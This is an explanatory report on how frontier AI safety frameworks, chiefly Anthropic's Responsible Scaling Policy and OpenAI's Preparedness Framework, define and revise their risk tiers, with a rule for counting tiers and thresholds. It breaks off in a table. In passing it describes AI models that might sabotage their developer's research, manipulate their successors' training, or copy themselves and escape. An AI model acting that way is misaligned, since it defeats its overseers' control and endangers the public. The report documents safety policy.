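# How many risk tiers frontier AI safety frameworks use, and why the counts changed

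## What is a risk tier, and how should tiers be counted?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy published by a company that builds highly capable AI models, stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI released the first ones in late 2023. Most frameworks sort models or risks into bands, called tiers here, and attach stricter duties to the higher ones. Companies differ in how many tiers they use and what the tiers measure, and several have changed their own. For example, OpenAI went from four to two in 2025, and Google DeepMind added an earlier threshold in 2026. Comparing these numbers requires a counting rule, because a company can remove a named tier from its scale and still keep all the same duties.

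### From a test result to a duty

Frameworks cover a small part of what can go wrong with AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is a survey by an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists four characteristics of a risk that belongs in a framework: the model adds danger beyond existing tools such as search engines, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too fast to stop or undo. Each member covers at least two of three domains, which are areas of danger that a framework treats separately: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, including models that rapidly improve themselves.

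Within a domain, the company starts with a threat model, which describes how somebody with access to the AI model could cause a catastrophe. It works out which ability the AI would have to contribute and sets that ability as a capability threshold, which triggers safeguards once a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic, the ability to give significant help with such weapons to people with only a basic technical background. (METR is a research non-profit that introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.) The company then tests its models, typically before release and also during training. If the results show that a model has the ability, the company must apply the safeguards.

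After adding safeguards, the company must decide whether the remaining danger is small enough to continue training the model or to release it. The Frontier Model Forum treats this decision as a threshold too, and describes the whole arrangement as "if-then", meaning that if a model has the ability, the protections must be in place before the company proceeds. A company does not have to build defences against abilities that no model yet has, but it decides in advance which abilities will require them. The arrangement depends heavily on the tests, because a test that misses an ability also delays the duty to add protections.

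### The Seoul commitments

The practice spread after 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Those without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

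*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, is more specific than most voluntary pledges. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and to explain how it chose those thresholds. It would go ahead with a model only if the residual risk, or the risk left after safeguards, stayed below them. In the extreme case it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

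METR had three policies to compare in August 2024. By March 2025 it had nine more, according to METR (2025), and IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. The commitments were voluntary, and some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, but the number of new policies around the French deadline suggests that the commitments had an effect.

The commitments did not fix a number of tiers. A note at the end allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, so a company could comply with one threshold or ten. At the close of the summit, however, the UK government announced that 27 nations would develop shared risk thresholds. More than two years later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI looked back on a pause in training in September 2026 and wrote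 that it still makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

Later rules also leave the number of tiers open. The European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, has signatories define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches its top tier would therefore need to add a higher one. California's Senate Bill 53 permits "multiple-tiered thresholds" but does not require them.

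### Tiers and boundaries

A tier is one band on a framework's scale of capability, risk or safeguards, and a boundary is the line between two adjacent tiers. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. These two boundaries make three tiers, because the range between them is also a tier. In general, *n* tiers on one scale have *n* − 1 boundaries.

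Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the nuclear figures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to explain what AI companies lack. They define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and a risk threshold as a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Nobody can yet reliably estimate such risks from AI. Testing what a model can do is easier, so companies use capability as a proxy for risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists capability thresholds as the approach that frameworks adopt most often.

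Koessler and colleagues would have companies derive the one from the other:

1. The company decides how much risk it would accept, for example how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.
2. It maps the pathways that lead from a model to that harm.
3. It finds the ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit, and puts the capability threshold there.
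4. It chooses safeguards that should bring the risk back under the limit.

Companies tend to skip the first step. Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits of this kind in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) still gave OpenAI's framework only 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI earned partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. The Seoul text had called for an explanation of how thresholds were defined, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI does not give one and that Google DeepMind leaves out the details of the analysis behind its thresholds.

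A boundary between tiers in an AI framework marks where a company judged that its duties should change, and an outsider usually cannot recompute it. The tiers have an order but no measurable width, so nobody can say that the step from a second tier to a third is as large as the step from a third to a fourth, let alone that it matches a step on another company's scale.

### What the tiers grade

Frameworks grade four different things. Some tiers, such as OpenAI's "High", grade capability, meaning what a model can do when testers try to draw out its full ability. Meta's outcome thresholds grade how far a model helps to bring about a named catastrophic outcome. Other tiers grade the safeguard standard, which is the set of protections a framework requires once a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) came to mean such a standard. A company can also grade residual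 risk, which depends on both the model and its protections.

A hypothetical model shows that capability, safeguard standards, residual risk and outcome grades don't always change together. Suppose tests find that the model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company puts it in an upper capability tier, adds filters that block such requests, and secures the model's files to prevent theft. The safeguard standard has risen and the residual risk has fallen, but the capability is unchanged. If the company then published the files for anyone to download, users could remove the filters, and the residual risk would rise again. A grade for outcomes may also change if the company considers how the model is released, as the Frontier Model Forum reports that Meta does.

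The labels "ASL-3", "High" and "CCL" refer to different kinds of things, so they can't be placed on one scale. Anthropic's "ASL-3" refers to protections, and OpenAI's "High" refers to an ability. "CCL", Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level, covers a whole class of thresholds set separately in each domain, so the term alone doesn't identify the domain or the threshold's position within it. Meta also has a "high" tier, but it grades how much a model helps towards a catastrophic scenario. Comparing two companies therefore requires comparing the descriptions behind their labels, which are sometimes similar. For example, Anthropic's weapons threshold and OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry both concern help to people with a basic technical background.

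Many of these descriptions depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. Companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry uses the tools available in 2021, whereas Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools available now. The same model can therefore offer large uplift over the 2021 tools but little over current ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which a series of models, each only slightly more helpful than what is already on the market, adds up to a large increase in danger without any one of them crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a company that keeps to one may hold itself back while less careful competitors go ahead.

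### The counting rule

Four counts are enough to compare a framework's scale with another company's, or with its own earlier version.

1. Named tiers are the bands to which the framework gives a name or a number.
2. Boundaries are the lines between adjacent tiers on one scale, in one domain. Some frameworks name only the upper bands and leave everything beneath them nameless. The nameless band is still a tier for this count, so two named tiers above it make two boundaries.
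3. Boundaries with a consequence are those whose crossing changes what the developer must do. A duty to test more often is a consequence; a new label in a report is not.
4. Thresholds summed over domains are the boundaries of all the domains added together.

A hypothetical company might have a framework with four tiers, Green, Yellow, Orange and Red, in each of three domains (biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research). Four tiers have three boundaries between them, so the framework has nine boundaries in all. When a model passes from Green to Yellow, the company writes the new colour in its report and does nothing else. At Orange, it must restrict who can use the model and protect the model's files against theft. At Red, it must stop training until an outside reviewer approves the safeguards. Only six of the nine boundaries, two per domain, therefore require the company to do more than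 report the change.

The company then merges the Green and Yellow tiers, leaving three named tiers instead of four. Every model that would have triggered a duty under the old framework triggers the same duty under the new one, even though a newspaper could accurately report that the company had cut a quarter of its safety levels. If the company also stops naming the merged tier, the count of named tiers falls to two, half the original number, and the duties still don't change.

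Deleting the line between Orange and Red would also leave three named tiers, but it would remove the company's duty to stop training.

| Version of the invented framework | Named tiers | Boundaries per domain | Boundaries with a consequence, per domain | Thresholds summed over three domains | Thresholds with a consequence, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Green and Yellow merged | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
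| Green and Yellow merged, with no name | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Orange and Red merged, Red's duty dropped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The rule misses some changes. A company could keep all four counts constant while rewriting Orange so that only a much more capable model reaches it, or while replacing a strict duty with a mild one. The counts show where the scale changed, but judging whether the framework became weaker requires comparing the wording before and after the change.

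Readers need to know how a company's tiers work to interpret its claims about a model. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest tier on OpenAI's scale, the finding covers only one domain, and crossing this threshold obliges OpenAI to have stronger safeguards even while it is developing the model. If a company reports that a model is "below High", and its framework has no boundary beneath High, the model could be barely able to write a working program or could have narrowly missed the threshold.

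## How many AI Safety Levels has Anthropic used, and why did their role change?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, named five AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and defined three of them. The policy has not listed levels since February 2026. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as the name for protections already in place, but it no longer uses the levels to set out what more capable models will need.

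### Version 1.0: levels modelled on biosafety

Anthropic (2023) based its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous biological materials. Anthropic likewise promised stricter measures for more capable models. Some measures dealt with the risks of people using a model. Others dealt with the risks of merely possessing one, because somebody might steal it or it might escape during internal use.

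- ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a program that only plays chess. It required no measures.
- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. For example, a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.
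- ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic would have to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely, and could release such a model only if expert testers failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.
- ASL-4 and ASL-5+ each had a row in Anthropic's table, but no abilities or measures. Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, and warned that the final definition would probably look very different.

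The biosafety analogy is weakest at the top of the scale. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, so people can study the danger before they write the precautions, but nobody had built an ASL-4 model in 2023. Anthropic therefore promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. Without this promise, the company could have reached the top of its scale with no rule for the next model. Each definition had to include tests for warning signs, and Anthropic would pause training if a model triggered those tests before the matching protections were ready.

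A pause is useful only if the tests give a warning early enough. Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in its effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as extra computing power. It aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become a real concern. A model that just missed triggering them could then grow fourfold before the next round and still be below that level.

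Under the counting rule, version 1.0 had five named tiers, three of which were defined. The two boundaries between the defined tiers both had consequences, because ASL-2 required basic protections and ASL-3 required stricter ones. Anthropic used one scale for the whole model rather than one per domain, so the total number of thresholds across domains was also two.

In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures, but that it was convenient to call a model an "ASL-3 model" if its abilities called for those measures. A model's level could therefore fall without any change to the model. For example, if defences against biological attacks improved, a model that had needed ASL-3 measures might need only ASL-2 measures.

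### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: thresholds separated from safeguards

Anthropic gave the term ASL a single meaning in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). From October 2024, an ASL Standard was a set of technical and operational measures, and models no longer had levels. In a change log that it reprinted in version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic said it wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model.

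For each capability threshold, Anthropic listed "Required Safeguards", which specify the ASL Standards that apply. Each ASL Standard consists of a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse by people with access to the model, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A threshold can require one part without the other, so a model might need ASL-3 security while ASL-2 is still enough for deployment. A single level for the whole model could not express this difference.

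Anthropic also changed which abilities required ASL-3 protections. Early signs of self-replication had been enough in version 1.0, but the company now believed that the level it had first chosen was too low to justify those protections. It turned that threshold into a checkpoint, at which a model would need further tests and Anthropic would speed up its work on stronger safeguards. The company also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, because such models could improve faster than anyone could evaluate them.

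The burden of proof in testing also changed. In version 1.0, a model stayed at its level until it triggered a test. From version 2.0, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Anthropic admitted in a review of its first year under the policy that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer.

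Version 2.0 appears, from the later change logs, to have had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for AI research and development. The checkpoint also counts as a boundary, because reaching it required Anthropic to do more testing. This gives three boundaries with consequences across the two domains, and two defined levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) followed on March 31, 2025. Anthropic added a second weapons threshold, for models that could help state programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two. The table shows the four thresholds as they stood six weeks later, in version 2.2.

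| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | Meet the ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources | Probably meet the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards, which had no details yet |
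| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Meet the ASL-3 Security Standard and make a case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability | Meet at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably make a similar case |

The CBRN-3 weapons threshold concerns novices, who may be numerous, while CBRN-4 concerns teams that already have expertise. Anthropic defined CBRN-4 as the ability to help people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Anthropic said it added the new thresholds to clarify which abilities would need more than ASL-3 protections.

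Splitting the research threshold served the same purpose, since automating a junior job is a much smaller step than doubling the speed of a whole field. The larger step, AI R&D-5, meant about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute within a single year, or roughly two years of growth at the 2018 to 2024 rate. Anthropic estimated that over that period the computing power used for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year, or 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

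The number in a threshold's name does not reliably give the number of the required standard. AI R&D-4, for example, calls for ASL-3 security.

Version 2.1 also dropped the requirement to define the next level by a deadline. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to a weapons threshold but far from a research threshold, so there may be no single moment when it "reaches ASL-3" and triggers the deadline for defining ASL-4. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it.

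The reason justifies the grouping, but the new promise also gave Anthropic more time. Under version 1.0, it would have had to define ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. Under version 2.1, it could apply ASL-3 protections while ASL-4 was still largely undefined. Anthropic had described abilities beyond ASL-3, in CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, but had not said what protections they would need.

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 defined two levels and named a third, ASL-4, without defining it. The glossary no longer had an entry for ASL-1. Five boundaries had consequences: two for weapons, two for AI research, and the checkpoint below the research thresholds. Cyberattacks had no threshold, but Anthropic listed them as an ability it would keep assessing until it knew where to set one.

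### The activation of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed the CBRN-3 threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. It then had to check that the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic had anticipated such a case in a footnote, which warned of a possibly long period when the company could not rule out the risk even though a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold.

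The protections included programs called classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and security against most thieves other than states. Anthropic expected meeting the security standard to take roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

Anthropic had also just narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, when all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2, excluded two groups from the threats the standard must protect against. These were employees with sophisticated access to the weights and employees working for a foreign state. Previously, only the most sophisticated of the second group had been explicitly excluded. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an insider. The argument is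 plausible for novices, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet shortly before it first had to meet it, and the change doesn't appear in any of the four counts.

The activation showed that a model's level can reflect what its developer does not know. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that they were unnecessary. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing was not strong evidence of high risk either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

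Anthropic handled the same problem differently for the research thresholds. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Instead of treating the model as having crossed the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report was close to the case that AI R&D-4 would have required, so Anthropic took on much of the duty without placing the model in the tier.

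### Version 3.0: what replaced the levels

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds:

- Non-novel chemical and biological weapons. The description is close to that of CBRN-3, without the radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons. The model can significantly help, for example, a team with experts and moderate resources to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.
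- High-stakes sabotage opportunities. People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model at work inside an AI company might, for example, manipulate the training of its successors.
- Automated research and development. The model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's working test was whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

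The sabotage threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. The same model could fall below the threshold at a company that uses AI sparingly and above it at one that lets AI run most of its research.

According to an appendix called "Notes on ASLs", Anthropic still uses the levels to refer to and distinguish between the protections it maintains for existing models. It no longer uses them for future models, because it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". For more capable models, it prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. The developer may choose the controls that support the argument. Anthropic conceded the drawback that organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

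The other major change is that the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, listing the two in separate columns next to each threshold. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. Its recommendation to the industry is stricter and would probably mean Security Level 4, a standard devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the old policy called this the ASL-4 Security Standard. Anthropic had expected to have to meet that standard itself once a model reached CBRN-4, but it now recommends an equivalent to everyone without promising to adopt it alone.

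For non-novel weapons, by contrast, Anthropic promises more than it recommends. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but on theft it recommends only precautions against opportunistic thieves. The wording of that recommendation is closer to the old ASL-2 Security Standard than to ASL-3.

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay a model, but made them depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker.

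Three of the four thresholds have a consequence for Anthropic under the counting rule. The two weapons thresholds determine which uses its protections must cover. Crossing the automated research threshold activates the duties to delay. It also requires an outside review if Anthropic removes important information from the public version of its Risk Report, a new assessment that it publishes every three to six months. At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in these reports. This threshold doesn't count, because the reports must cover sabotage whether or not a model has crossed it.

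### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one did not produce the clear public evidence that might have persuaded governments and other companies to act. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to favour competitiveness and growth. Third, the protections envisaged for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, RAND's Security Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, and RAND says this level is not currently possible. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to comply with, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

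Williams and Freund report a further reason for the change. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very burdensome protections or even to pause.

These reasons do not all support the same change. The difficulty of acting alone is a reason to make promises depend on competitors, but Anthropic could have done that and kept the levels, for instance by recommending ASL-4 to the industry under its old name. The rigidity of fixed lists is a reason to drop the levels, but not to weaken any promise. Ambiguity explains less than it appears to, because version 3.0 still has capability thresholds and they are no easier to measure. Anthropic's gain was that an uncertain test result would no longer commit it to protections it might be unable to build.

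Anthropic also credited the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and said ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it fits the record. Anthropic implemented ASL-3, which had a detailed definition and an achievable standard, but dropped ASL-4 while it was still largely undefined and had no achievable standard.

### Williams and Freund's assessment

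Williams and Freund, who write for themselves and not for the Centre, at first disliked version 3.0 but viewed it more favourably after studying it closely. Their main concern was the end of the promise to pause. Anthropic had described the old policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and it removed this language from the new one. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause faces public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators, but they expect a much weaker reaction if a company reports that the risk is too high and justifies the release anyway.

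Williams and Freund nevertheless prefer the new policy, which openly drops the promise and adds other measures, to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, but it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could also have kept the promise and relied on an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the danger would then be small. Williams and Freund argue that using this exception would have encouraged the company to call its contribution small even when it was not.

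Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they read the footnote as making the promise conditional, so they think little was lost. Someone who believes the promise would have restrained Anthropic will see a larger loss. Williams and Freund acknowledge that many people had understood the promise as binding, that Anthropic did not correct that impression, and that some now trust the company less.

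They make several other criticisms:

- Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without adding Risk Reports or anything similar.
- If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.
- Anthropic could have promised more on its own account, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.
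- Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

They value the Risk Reports because these also cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally, and because Anthropic must explain in them why it went ahead. They also welcome the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals, as more concrete than the old references to an undefined ASL-4.

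Anthropic kept its weapons safeguards but dropped a protection against AI research risks. Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any protections already in place, yet their own comparison of the versions shows that version 3.0 has no equivalent of AI R&D-4 and that its single research threshold corresponds to the much higher AI R&D-5. Removing AI R&D-4 also removed the duty to make a case that the risks were acceptable, two weeks after Anthropic had reported that it was struggling to rule that threshold out. The new sabotage threshold covers much of the same danger, but Anthropic only expects to be able to argue that its models will not carry out such sabotage, which is weaker than the earlier requirement.

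They also note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and the references to cyber operations from its policy without explaining why. The company may have decided that these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, but the number of thresholds stayed at four. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on April 2 and clarified the automated research threshold. Readers had pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI improves, and Anthropic meant the speed. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily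 achieve this, because twice the work does not always produce twice the progress.

Under version 3.1, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it.

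At the end of April, version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, from May 26, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, calls the sabotage threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" and describes it almost as before. The research threshold is harder to reach than in version 3.1. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. A company that had seen an unusually fast period before AI began to contribute would therefore need a larger acceleration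 to reach the threshold.

The counts for all versions are as follows. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, the figures for AI research include the checkpoint.

| Version | AI Safety Levels | Boundaries in each domain | Boundaries with a consequence, summed | Thresholds summed over domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | 3 defined, 2 more named | 2, on one scale for the whole model | 2 | 2 |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | 2 defined | Weapons 1, AI research 2 | 3 | 3 |
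| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | 2 defined, 1 more named | Weapons 2, AI research 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | None defined for future models; "ASL-3" kept for existing protections | Weapons 2, sabotage 1, AI research 1 | 3 | 4 |

The number of defined levels fell while the number of thresholds rose, until version 3.0 reduced both. The additions in 2025 were thresholds, so a count of levels alone would miss them.

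### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use shorter names for the 2026 policy's chemical and biological (CB) weapons thresholds. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* shows that CB-2 is the threshold for novel weapons. It is a summary of part of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. CB-1 is presumably the threshold for non-novel weapons, since the policy has only two CB thresholds.

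CB-1 roughly continues the older CBRN-3, and CB-2 replaces CBRN-4. The numbers in CB-1 and CB-2 don't refer to AI Safety Levels, so a model that has crossed CB-1 but not CB-2 receives ASL-3 protections.

Version 3.3 substantially changed the CB-2 threshold but kept its label. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping, for example, a team with experts and moderate resources. According to ConductAtlas, the model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it lets a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred experts in the world.

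ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called this a clarification and not a change of substance. But a model that greatly speeds up a capable team, but cannot replace the specialist the team lacks, could meet the old description and fail to meet the new one. In another respect, the threshold became easier to cross, because the old description required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one also covers weapons with comparable consequences.

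## Why did OpenAI go from four risk levels to two in 2025?

OpenAI's first framework rated each danger on four tiers: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025 the company dropped Low and Medium because, it said, they had played no part in its work. None of OpenAI's obligations had depended on whether a danger was Low or Medium, so the change had little effect on what it had to do. OpenAI made more important changes in the same document when it stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, rewrote the definitions of High and Critical, and replaced the test that a dangerous model had to pass before release.

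### The Beta framework of December 2023

OpenAI (2023) released its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* three months after Anthropic's first policy. The framework covered four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy (the ability to act, copy itself or carry out AI research with little human help). Anthropic used a single scale for the whole model at the time. OpenAI used a separate scale for each category because a model's abilities improve at different rates, and the company wanted its commitments to apply as soon as any one category became more dangerous.

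The CBRN category shows what the four tiers meant:

- Low: the model gives information about as useful as a textbook or a search engine.
- Medium: it gives existing experts meaningfully better help to create a known threat, for example through practical know-how or details of suppliers.
- High: it lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or lets anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course in biology, create a CBRN threat.
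- Critical: it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a germ that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. A model also reached Critical if it let anyone at all create a known threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human help once connected to the right equipment.

OpenAI called its estimates for the upper three tiers speculative. It said it used a graded scale to prepare early for growing threats and match its protections to them.

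OpenAI was to give every model two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, it would test versions without protections, including copies trained further for a particular kind of misuse, to find the worst the model could do. For the post-mitigation score, it would run the same tests on the model with protections in place, such as training it to refuse requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users.

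OpenAI's main duties depended on these scores:

1. If a model reached High before mitigation, OpenAI had to secure it against theft.
2. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below after mitigation.
3. OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored High or below after mitigation, although work to make the model safer could continue.

Under the counting rule, four categories with four tiers each make sixteen graded cells and twelve boundaries. The boundary between Medium and High determined whether OpenAI could release a model, and the boundary between High and Critical determined whether it could keep developing one. Each category had both, so eight of the twelve boundaries had a consequence. When a model moved from Low to Medium, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, would review the change to the scorecard, but OpenAI did not have to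 strengthen the model's protections.

GPT-4o's scorecard shows how little the lower tiers affected a release. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the Safety Advisory Group recommended rating the model, before mitigations, as borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories. A model's overall score was its highest score in any category, so GPT-4o was Medium overall and OpenAI could release it. The rules would also have allowed the release if all four scores had been Low or all four Medium. A forum post about the card, also titled *GPT-4o system card*, said at the time that Medium thresholds "don't matter at all". OpenAI gave much the same reason when it dropped them eight months later.

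### Version 2 and the stated reason

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* took effect on April 15, 2025. It defines a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

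High and Critical now refer only to what a model can do. Under the Beta, protections could lower a model's score from High to Medium. Under version 2, a model with High capability stays at High however good its safeguards are, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately.

| Category | High | What OpenAI must do at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
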